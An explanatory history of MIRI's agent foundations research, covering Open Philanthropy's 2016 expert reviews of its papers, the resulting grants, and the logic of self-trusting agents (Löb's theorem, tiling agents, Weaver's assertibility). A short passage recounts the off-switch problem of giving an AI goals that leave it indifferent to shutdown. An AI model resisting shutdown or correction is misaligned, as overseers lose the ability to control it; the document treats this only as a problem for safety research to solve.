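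Yudkowsky valued Löb's theorem as a precise case of a wider weakness in theories of reasoning. The defender was worried that people would build powerful AI by trial and error without understanding it. Neither expected the theorem itself to cause a disaster. The defender thought the most likely case was that nobody could build powerful AI without a deep understanding of reasoning. Its builders would then have to acquire that understanding, and MIRI's work would hardly matter. The research was a bet on a less likely case, in which people could build powerful AI without the theory but would be safer with it.

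Developers have since built very capable systems without any such theory, so the condition for the bet has largely been met. This doesn't settle whether the theory would make those systems safer. The critic concluded that a good account of reasoning about reasoning would plausibly matter, but that Löb's theorem was not obviously a sensible place to start.

Another reader asked why anyone should study this model of self-improvement, when one could also model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy or on a chess program that adjusts how it values positions. If there were ten billion equally likely models, the reader argued, work on one would almost certainly be wasted, and it would be better to wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky answered that he would be interested in a paper about an economy that builds another economy while keeping its basic prices stable,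 and that any first model lets people say exactly what it cannot do. His answer fairly describes how research gets started, but it doesn't explain why this starting point should lead to the systems that companies would build.

### What would count as failure

Yudkowsky wrote Soares an email about what progress in AI safety looks like. Open Philanthropy saw excerpts before the 2016 reviews began, and Soares later published parts of it. Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. At first people only joke that the person holding it might be in danger. Next they recognise the open problem of how to give an AI goals that leave it indifferent to being switched off. Then they find a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and much later one that works with real machine learning. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such goals had failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot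 of progress because it gave other people something definite to fix.

He expected the techniques that ended up in safe AI to have "very simple cores", perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not spent five years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused and was "grasping at complicated results" to understand a little more. He compared this with causal models, whose main idea is simple even though Judea Pearl proved many clever and difficult things about it.

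Yudkowsky has a point, because simple ideas often look obvious afterwards, but a funder would find his view hard to apply. He takes difficulty as a sign of confusion, even in a proof that reviewers admire, and expects reviewers to be unimpressed by a good idea with an easy proof. Since reviewers are also unimpressed by bad ideas, their reaction can't help an outsider tell good ideas from bad ones. Soares also wrote down forecasts before the reviews, and he too expected most reviewers to be lukewarm.

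Some of the tests MIRI's researchers proposed were too easy to pass. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky said it would be significant progress if someone listed five key properties that his model lacked, so even thorough criticism of the paper would have counted towards its success.

*Unbounded analysis* gives a stricter test, which is whether anyone can write a program that would solve the problem on an unlimited computer. Yudkowsky warned against papers that represent the difficult part with a symbol without explaining how to calculate it. A paper might handle the anvil problem, for example, just by adding a term for "the value of everything that changes or destroys the agent". Another warning sign was a paper that was too easy to write. Outsiders can apply the program test, and logical induction passes it because it is a fully specified algorithm. But a program can pass and still have no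 bearing on real AI.

In his email, Yudkowsky expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems so clearly that other people, especially future graduate students, could see that they were open. If he was right, outsiders could check the approach in a different way, by watching whether new people took up the problems. The workshops did bring in several researchers whom MIRI hired, but few of the logicians who visited kept working on its questions.

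Soares hoped that MIRI's intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving or failing to solve problems. He had set what he called a very ambitious target, which was for MIRI to have a version of AIXI by 2020 that is fully part of the world it reasons about. MIRI missed the target. That is evidence about how hard the problem was, but weaker evidence about whether solving it would have made AI safer.

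Soares traced most of his disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers on that question to two judgements. He thought that making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than they expected, and that basic research was more likely than they believed to change which kind of AI people built first. Reviewers could not settle either point by checking the mathematics in MIRI's papers, and Daniel Dewey, who had far more time than the reviewers to hear the argument, was not persuaded either.

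## What expert reviewers said in 2016

When Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to MIRI in 2016, it assessed the quality of the mathematics separately from its relevance to AI safety. It asked outside academics how new, difficult and sound the work was, and asked its own technical advisers how much progress the work represented and whether more of it would make AI safer.

### How the review worked

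MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about how a system can reason about itself. Open Philanthropy wanted to judge whether further hires would do valuable work, so it had asked MIRI to favour newer staff. This also made it less likely that the reviewers would assess something Christiano had helped write.

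Two of the four advisers and one or two of the eight external reviewers read each of the four written papers. The fifth result, logical induction, had no write-up yet, and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential, so Dewey and Christiano heard it in person and wrote the only reviews of it. Dewey spent much of his 100 hours on relevance and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. At the end, the funder's staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

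The external reviewers filled in a questionnaire. One question was how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The sample answers ranged from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work that only a few people in the field could do.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by advisers. The reviews cover only the three finished papers, and one of the four advisers did not give permission to publish.

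### Reflection in HOL

The most favourable external review was of a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. They had added a form of self-reasoning to HOL, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step). If users assume that large enough sets exist, they can show that whatever a copy of the system proves is true, and they can nest such copies to any depth chosen in advance.

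As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built this before for a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, because few people have enough knowledge of mathematical logic and enough programming skill. Someone with both could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but it was harder to predict how long the design would take.

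The reviewer mainly criticised Fallenstein and Kumar for not having tried their method on a real case. They had in mind software that checks a new version of itself before installing it, but had not built any. They also did not seem to have written a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such software would need. The reviewer called the project "high-risk-high-reward" and wanted a demonstration that would impress expert programmers who had never used a proof assistant.

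Soares agreed with this assessment. Kumar was already leading a follow-on project funded by the Future of Life Institute, but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed work. Soares added that MIRI wanted to encourage developers of verification software to build tools that could handle self-modifying systems.

The two advisers who reviewed the paper liked it too, though both doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it addressed. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". The other rated it about as promising as other safety research.

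### Inductive coherence

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) tried to define sensible probabilities for a reasoner that has not finished its calculations. A program can only approximate coherent probabilities. It can produce a series of estimates that become coherent in the limit, but that requirement is weak, because the program could give a theorem any probability until it found a proof and then change it to 1.

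The definition applies to a program that produces new estimates at each stage n. It also uses sequences of sentences that are easy to list, in the sense that another program can output the nth sentence within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The estimates are inductively coherent if they meet three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each sentence in an easily listed sequence provably implies the next, then the probability of the nth sentence at stage n settles down to some value.
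3. Suppose there are three easily listed sequences and, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. Then the probabilities of those three sentences at stage n have a sum that tends to 1.

These conditions force the program to detect patterns early. If one sequence in condition 3 is an easily listed sequence of theorems and the other two repeat a contradiction, the three probabilities must sum to almost 1 at late stages. The probabilities of the contradictions tend to 0, so the probability of the nth theorem must tend to 1. This holds even if the proofs get longer so quickly that the program cannot find the nth one by stage n.

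Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the definition. It works like Demski's earlier method, but draws random programs instead of single sentences, and keeps or discards each program's whole list of claims. Stage n uses 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each, so stage 5 uses 1,024 random bits. Calculating a sentence's probability directly at that stage would require checking 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, a 309-digit number.

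Both external reviewers objected to the running time. One, who was working on decisions under limited computing power, pointed out that it was doubly exponential in n and guessed that any other method would be about as slow. The paper did not discuss the issue.

This reviewer also saw no reason to think these were the right properties, and questioned why a decision-maker should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The paper has a partial answer, since condition 2 helps to prove that probabilities tend to 0 along an endless list of mutually exclusive sentences. The reviewer also pointed out that someone who has to act at an early stage needs to know how close the current estimate is to its final value, and strongly suspected that no program could work this out in general. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, it was unclear whether even the final value would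 be a useful probability.

The second reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. This reviewer thought Garrabrant and colleagues were trying to give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, but they used that example to show what their definition does not guarantee.

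Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave an example. Peano arithmetic (PA) has infinitely many axioms because it needs a separate induction axiom for each property of numbers. Demski's earlier method treats these axioms independently, so the chance that it accepts all of them is zero, and it cannot reason about what would follow if PA were true. In the new method, a single randomly chosen program can list all the axioms at once, and each program has a nonzero chance of being chosen.

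Soares was less worried about speed, because MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. It was starting from ideals that no computer can carry out, such as Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program that could have produced the data. Compared with that, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", and that was progress. This is a fair answer about speed, but Soares didn't respond to the reviewer's worry about early estimates, which applies however fast the computer is.

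His comment about low-hanging fruit on strange branches replied to the same reviewer's closing remark that MIRI's researchers were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had asked readers to take that remark with a huge grain of salt, and was enthusiastic about the general area.

The adviser whose review is public thought the paper was much better written than most conference submissions. But a system could satisfy the definition and still be certain, at a given stage, of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct any mistake with more computing time. The adviser thought safety depended more on avoiding errors like this than on eventually spotting every pattern.

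### Online learning with unbounded delays

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor approached the π example in a different paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016). In online learning, a learner makes a prediction in each round, then sees the answer and is penalised for any error. The usual aim is low regret, meaning a total penalty not much larger than that of the best forecaster in some class. In this paper, the answers arrive late, and the delays can grow without limit, as they might if each answer came from a longer computation than the last.

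Standard methods can fail under these conditions, as a simplified version of the paper's counterexample shows. Suppose the rounds come in runs of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One fair coin toss per run sets the answer for every round in it, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the learner sees the answers only when the run ends. The best policy is to predict ½ every time.

Suppose the penalty is the squared error and the third toss comes up heads. By the end of that run, a forecaster that always predicts 1 has a total penalty of at most 110, even if the first two tosses were tails. A forecaster that always predicts ½ has a total of 277.5. A learner that relies on past results will therefore start the next run, which lasts 10,000 rounds, by following the first forecaster. If the coin comes up tails, the learner's penalty for that run is about 10,000, compared with 2,500 for predicting ½. The same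 thing can happen in every later run, on a larger scale.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on rounds far enough apart for the learner to have seen the previous answer, so each toss counts once. The paper proves that if the class contains a Bayes-optimal forecaster, one whose predictions have the lowest expected penalty given the observations so far, then EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's. It also bounds how long this takes, with the comment that calling these bounds weak "is an understatement".

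#### The gaps in the proof

One external reviewer, who knew the research on delayed feedback in detail, thought the proof did not establish the result. The problems were in Lemma 7, the claim that an optimal forecaster's score never gets arbitrarily bad. The argument relies on the forecaster's errors averaging out to zero, given what it could have known when it made each prediction.

The reviewer pointed out that the lemma's definitions used the total number of rounds that EvOp would compare. That number depends on the future, so the definitions might use information the forecaster did not have. The proof also applied an inequality to a random quantity, though the inequality holds only for fixed ones. It relied on the unproven assumption that the variables formed a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends on the past only through the step just before it. The reviewer suspected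 that all this could be repaired "with considerable effort", and suggested how to deal with the random quantity.

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote an erratum, and the authors revised the paper in September, keeping the main theorem. They explained that EvOp chooses a round for comparison using only earlier observations, so its choice reveals nothing about the answer. They also stated the inequality for fixed numbers and then added up the cases, much as the reviewer had suggested.

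#### The missed literature

The reviewer also listed earlier work that the paper had missed or misdescribed. For example, *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi, 2015) had shown that standard algorithms keep regret within a constant multiple of √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. The reviewer asked why MIRI had not simply tried exponential weighting, the best-known method, in which a forecaster loses influence exponentially as its penalties build up.

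Soares answered that the coin example was designed to defeat exactly this method. It also defeats a version that gradually forgets old results. He was right, and the example is consistent with the earlier theorem. In a run of L rounds, the delays add up to roughly L²/2, so √D grows in proportion to L. The theorem's bound on regret then grows just as quickly, so it does not guarantee that the average regret per round will shrink. If the paper had made this comparison, the reviewer might not have needed to ask. The revised version cites Quanrud and Khashabi, but it still describes another group's results as requiring bounded delays, which the reviewer had said was wrong.

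#### How hard was it?

The specialist thought that a junior professor or postdoc with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other external reviewer thought any competent graduate student could do it in "a day or two". The main theorem is about what the algorithm's predictions converge to, but this reviewer based the estimate on the mistaken belief that the main result was that the algorithm finishes in finite time.

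The second reviewer also knew of no other work on unbounded delays, although the specialist's list included some, and considered the setting too general for useful theory. Researchers have since obtained results for unbounded delays under different assumptions. For example, *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) describes a single learner that handles them by adjusting how quickly it learns.

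MIRI did not dispute that the result was easy. Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the second review, and in the comments on his post *MIRI update and fundraising case*, he said the proof had taken less than a week. But he thought the specialist had underrated the result, because EvOp succeeds in environments where standard methods fail.

The adviser who reviewed this paper made a deeper objection. The paper assumes that the class contains a Bayes-optimal forecaster. The adviser thought this in effect assumed that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well, and so avoided the main difficulty. Soares replied that the aim was to predict computations of every kind, and that strong assumptions were part of what made this possible at all.

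### What the pair meant to MIRI

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016) had introduced these two papers as "perhaps our most significant results from the past year". One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the other a way to learn how often claims of a given kind are true. MIRI was excited to have separated and formalised two different notions of good reasoning. It added that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile, and left open whether one algorithm could do both. In September, after the reviews, Soares wrote that neither paper was "particularly compelling on its own".

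Each external reviewer assessed one paper, so none of them had to judge the two approaches together. The adviser who reviewed inductive coherence did notice the difficulty of reconciling them, and could imagine being more excited about that problem. Attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction, which is a good reason to think the papers were more useful than they looked. The external reviewers could not have known this, because MIRI had not yet published the result.

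### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked MIRI to predict their results. Soares gave probabilities that external reviewers would find each paper good, bad or "meh". The reviewers did not use these labels, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on what they wrote.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | External reviews |
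|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | One, favourable |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, unenthusiastic |
| Unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two, mostly negative |
| Optimal predictors (unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Unpublished; Open Philanthropy called the reviews of this draft "very mixed" |
| Grain of truth | 40% or more | – | – | None |

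Soares was right that most reviewers would not be impressed. Of the five published external reviews, one was favourable, while his probabilities implied an average of less than one. The favourable review was of the HOL paper, which he had given only a 10% chance of impressing its reviewer. He had expected most readers not to understand that paper, and a few to dismiss it because of Gödel's theorems. The reviewer understood it and found it "exceptionally well-written".

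He also predicted some of the criticisms. He thought people would say the mathematics of inductive coherence was correct but perhaps not hard, and that its purpose was unclear. He expected people to complain that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications, and the specialist and an adviser both did.

He was most clearly wrong about the proofs, having said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws or if anyone called the delays result incorrect. The specialist found that the proof failed to establish the theorem, but did not say the theorem was false. The authors fixed the problems, so this was a failure of care in writing the proof and not a sign that the idea was wrong.

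The forecasts were low-confidence, as MIRI (2016) said when it announced the grant. They are also weak evidence about the value of the work, since MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

### The choice of papers

Soares thought *A formal solution to the grain of truth problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) was the paper most likely to impress reviewers, but Open Philanthropy left it out of the review. It appeared in the refereed proceedings of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading AI conference. The problem is to find a large class of strategies for agents that learn about each other, such that each agent gives some probability to what the others will actually do. MIRI submitted the paper, but it did not meet the funder's other criteria. One of these may have been distance from Christiano, who had co-written an earlier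 paper on the reflective oracles that the solution uses.

Gregory Lewis, who had first criticised MIRI's lack of tangible results more than four years earlier, took this up in the discussion under *MIRI update and fundraising case*. He thought submitting easy papers was a surprising mistake when people doubted the quality of MIRI's research. He would have sent the papers that academics were most likely to admire. He was also unconvinced that the reviewers hadn't had enough time to understand MIRI, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. He wrote that this explanation made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

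Soares attributed the choice of papers to an honest miscommunication. He had warned Beckstead that external reviewers were unlikely to think much of the two papers on logical uncertainty. He meant that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability, but Open Philanthropy thought he meant only that the external reviews would be poor evidence. MIRI had published just ten papers on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, so it had few alternatives. He might have sent the grain of truth paper and Critch's paper on a version of Löb's theorem for limited reasoners to show technical skill. He also admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process.

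The omission matters because the sample was so small. One more favourable review would have brought the total to two out of six or seven. But it would not have changed the reviewers' findings on the other papers, which MIRI itself had listed among its most important results.

Because the reviewers were anonymous, readers can't check how well each one knew the subject, and the reviews suggest that this varied. The two who read the delays paper contradicted each other about whether earlier work existed. The reviewers also couldn't ask MIRI questions before they finished, and a short exchange could have cleared up the point about exponential weighting.

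### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. Reviewers disagreed about Kosoy's draft, but apart from that and the HOL paper, they thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would have done substantially more.

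This comparison is fairly close to the external reviewers' time estimates, which were under a year for the HOL paper and no more than a month or two for the delays paper. It doesn't account for how few people could have written the HOL paper. Lewis thought the comparison was unfair for another reason, because the five items were only some of MIRI's work. Even so, at least seven people had worked on those five items.

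The funder also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early to explain in detail the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. It had helped other researchers and organisations get started, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people to work on AI safety, using more varied approaches.

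The funder's other main reason was doubt about its own judgement. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics for longest, tended to be the most optimistic. But the funder worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no experience of machine learning. It thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure to signal substantial value without full endorsement.

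MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. But it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers on logical uncertainty had been steps in the right direction, because of the result they led to.

### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI thoroughly after two years, and to need a stronger case before continuing to fund it. In 2017, sooner than planned, it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual $1.25 million was not far below the amount it had declined to give in 2016, and would cover about half of MIRI's budget.

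Open Philanthropy's main reason for making a large grant to MIRI was a very positive review of logical induction. It did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

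A single enthusiastic expert is limited evidence, particularly when others with similar credentials were less excited, and the funder seems to have treated it that way. It said that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical about the value of the research. But it now found it more credible that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which was enough for a funder willing to take risks.

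The change came quickly enough that Lewis lost two bets. He had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable, and Shulman had him pay the money to MIRI. He lost the other bet, recorded in *Bet Payoff 1*, after four months. That bet was that Open Philanthropy would not report more confidence in MIRI or increase MIRI's grant within two years.

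## Can a reasoner trust its own proofs?

The HOL paper, which the 2016 reviewers liked best, was a late attempt at a problem that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of another agent much like itself, with the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the draft's abstract, the most straightforward way to model this runs into the Löbian obstacle, which technical methods can avoid, but the underlying puzzles remain only partly solved.

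### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose an agent has a goal and a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA) with some axioms about its surroundings. It performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Since the agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, it needs a general argument:

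1. The successor performs an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor performs will achieve the goal.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program, but it cannot complete step 2. For each possible action, T would have to prove "if T proves that this action achieves the goal, then it does". By Löb's theorem, T proves such a sentence only if it already proves that the action achieves the goal. If T proved all these sentences, it would therefore prove that every action achieves the goal, and the agent's rule would allow it to do anything. A useful theory does not prove them all, so the agent cannot approve the successor.

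The result is strange because the agent already acts on proofs in T. If the successor showed it a finished proof, the agent could check every line and accept the conclusion, but it cannot say beforehand that the conclusion will be true. The same applies to the agent's own future self, so the agent has no better reason to trust its own later decisions.

### Running out of levels

A theory can include the assumption that a weaker theory is sound, meaning that everything the weaker theory proves is true. Starting with PA as T₀, we can build a sequence of theories by adding to each one the assumption that the previous one is sound. This assumption consists of one axiom for each property that arithmetic can express: for every number n, if the previous theory proves that n has the property, then n has it. Alan Turing studied a similar sequence in his doctoral thesis. Aaronson's *What Alan T. did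 for his PhD* describes a version in which each theory asserts only that the ones before it are consistent.

An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ proves that the theorems of T₂ are true. That successor can approve an agent that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor, so the chain ends after three successors.

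Starting at a higher level delays the end of the line of successors but does not prevent it. Logicians can extend the tower past all the finite levels, to a theory that lets an agent trust every one of them. But that agent has to give its successor a particular lower level, perhaps level one million, which fixes the number of generations left. Extending the tower further does not help, because the ordinals that number its levels cannot decrease for ever.

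The descendants can also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it proves that PA proves each case and that whatever PA proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can therefore prove something that its successor, which uses PA, cannot.

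People seem to manage without such a tower. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* suggests that an agent should, as people do, believe that its logic is sound without making that belief part of the logic, and test the belief against experience. A commenter objected that the logic and the belief together form a larger system, which trusts the original logic but not itself. The author replied that the successor does not need the belief, because the agent only has to trust the successor's proofs in the original logic. But a successor without the belief cannot approve a successor of its own, so the proposal seems to amount to one extra level of the tower.

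### An endless line of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the line for ever. One reverses the direction of trust, using an endless list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory has an axiom that the next one is sound.

The simplest version is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their indices, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can also prove that whatever T₁ proves is true. It can therefore prove the same about itself, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

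Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by adding a condition. For instance, Tₙ might trust the next theory only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and each theory can prove it for its own n by calculation. But T₀ cannot prove the condition for every n, because that would mean proving ZF consistent. T₀ therefore can't shift its proofs along the list, and it remains consistent.

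The drawback is that T₀ proves a false statement, that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, and so it proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. An endless chain of trust can also lead to false beliefs about what the agents will do, as in the story from the December 2013 workshop where every agent expects a later one to press the button. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed that in one model based on logic, naive approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or bring back the Löbian obstacle.

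At the same workshop, Fallenstein and Christiano found an infinite sequence of sound theories, meaning theories that prove nothing false. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, but not that it is sound. Fallenstein explains in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in the earlier sequence were consistent but unsound.

This weaker trust is still useful. Suppose a consistent theory proves that a program never overwrites a certain file. If the program did overwrite the file, one could confirm this by running it, so the theory would also prove that it does and would contradict itself. An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can therefore trust the theory's proofs that something never happens. It can't trust proofs that something will eventually happen in the same way, because a consistent theory can prove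 such a claim even when it is false.

### What logicians already knew

Logicians had already proved that such a list exists. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a computer could generate an endless list of reasonable theories in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) credits the answer to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who showed that a computer can do this even if all the theories are sound extensions of PA. Books from 1985 and 1997 record the theorem, and the title of Fallenstein's note nearly states it. Fallenstein and Christiano's construction may still have been useful for modelling agents.

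Löb's theorem implies that no computer can generate a list of theories in which every theory is sound and proves that the next one is sound. Suppose a computer could generate such a list, and let D be the true sentence that each theory in it extends PA and proves the next one sound. We then add D to every theory.

1. Each enlarged theory proves that the next original theory is sound and so does not refute D. Hence it proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent.
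2. Let X be the sentence "if D is true, then all the enlarged theories are inconsistent". If PA proved X, every enlarged theory would prove that the next one is inconsistent. By step 1 it also proves the opposite, so it would be inconsistent itself.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
4. D is true, so T₀ together with D is inconsistent. This means that T₀ refutes a true sentence and is not sound after all.

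A cleverer condition therefore could not have removed the false belief from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's list. Anyone who wants an endless list has to accept either some false theorems or a weaker kind of trust.

The known examples of endless descending lists are also artificial. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* notes that they generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone. *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022) quotes the logician Peter Koellner as saying that the theories that "arise in nature" contain no descending chains under a closely related ordering. The condition about ZF is similarly artificial, because it is there only to stop the agents from noticing that the list repeats and has nothing to do with what they are trying to achieve.

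### One theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their other construction parametric polymorphism. All the agents use the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. For each sentence, the theory has the axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves the sentence, then the sentence is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next κ days. A parent agent is considering building a child agent that will take over tomorrow.

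1. The child will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ days, starting tomorrow.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can use the axiom to conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 days, starting tomorrow.
3. If the parent also knows that today is safe, it has κ safe days starting today, as its own rule requires.
4. If κ is 0, the rule requires nothing.

The parent can therefore build the child, which can approve its own successor in the same way. Each agent loses a day when it relies on the next one, but the next one starts again with κ days, so the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely.

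The theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, then the axioms are true when κ is 6, and so is everything they imply. The same step leads from 6 to 7 and so on. An outsider can conclude that nothing will ever go wrong, although the agents prove this only for κ days.

The method is better suited to preventing things than to getting them done. If the goal is to press a button by day κ, counting today as day 0, the parent cannot leave the job to its child, because κ might be 0. This rules out endless procrastination but also some sensible delegation. κ does not correspond to anything in an agent's surroundings, so it's hard to say what the agent would mean by believing in it.

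### Weaver's assertible sentences

The mathematician Nik Weaver, of Washington University in St. Louis, tried changing what a reasoner says about its own proofs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. He describes four situations in which it seems that the machine should act, but it cannot:

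- An assistant that uses the same theory reports a proof of A. The machine can conclude only that A is provable, so it has to check the whole proof itself.
- The machine shows that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long to write out.
- A says that every number has some property. The machine has proved that each separate case is provable, but it can't get from there to A.
- The machine has proved "either A is true or A is provable". It should act in both cases, but it cannot tell which one it is in. Cameron Freer suggested this version.

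One obvious remedy, letting the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable, deals with the assistant and the long proof but not with the other two situations. No consistent theory that includes PA can always allow the step from "each case is provable" to "every case is true". Take the property of not coding a proof of 0 = 1. Any number n either has this property, which a calculation confirms, or codes such a proof, in which case the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. The theory can therefore prove that each case is provable, and the step would give it a proof of its own consistency.

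Deleting all mention of provability doesn't work either. PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing the references to proving turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

#### Keeping half of the equivalence

Weaver's alternative to provability is assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a derivation in any particular formal system. His axioms include what he calls capture (if A, then A is assertible) but not the converse, which he calls release (if A is assertible, then A). Weaver thinks release is circular, though it may sound obvious, because it guarantees the conclusion of every proof, including proofs that use release.

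Weaver also has to change the logic. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would not be assertible, but by capture it would be. So L is false, and by capture "not L" is assertible. In ordinary logic, it also follows from L being false that L is assertible, so a contradiction is assertible. Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, where showing that a statement cannot be false does not show that it is true. He can prove that L is not unassertible, but he can't conclude that it is assertible.

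He then adds an axiom saying that the system's other axioms are all assertible. The system can now prove, by induction on the length of the proof, that each of its theorems is assertible, because the axioms are assertible and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to another assertible sentence. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, since the system proves only that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true.

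The last component is a rule that lets the machine act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. The rule covers all four situations. If the assistant has proved A, or the machine knows that a very long proof exists, then A is assertible. If each case of a general claim is provable, then each case is assertible, and by one of Weaver's axioms so is the general claim. "A is true or A is provable" also implies "A is assertible", because each alternative implies it.

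#### Is "assertible" enough to act on?

Weaver proves that if the underlying theory is sound, his system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. We can therefore conclude, from outside the system, that a machine following the rule for claims about numbers will not act on a false one. Consistency alone is not enough, because if the underlying theory is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

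Weaver points out that counting every sentence as assertible satisfies his axioms, so the machine cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Its proof that all its theorems are assertible therefore gives it no way to tell justified claims from unjustified ones. Weaver gives designers a good reason to build in the rule, but the machine has no proof that the rule is safe, so it still doesn't fully trust itself.

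Weaver did not think he had solved the main problem, in which one agent gives another general permission to act. One option is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act, as in the case of the trusted assistant. For a self-modifying AI, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

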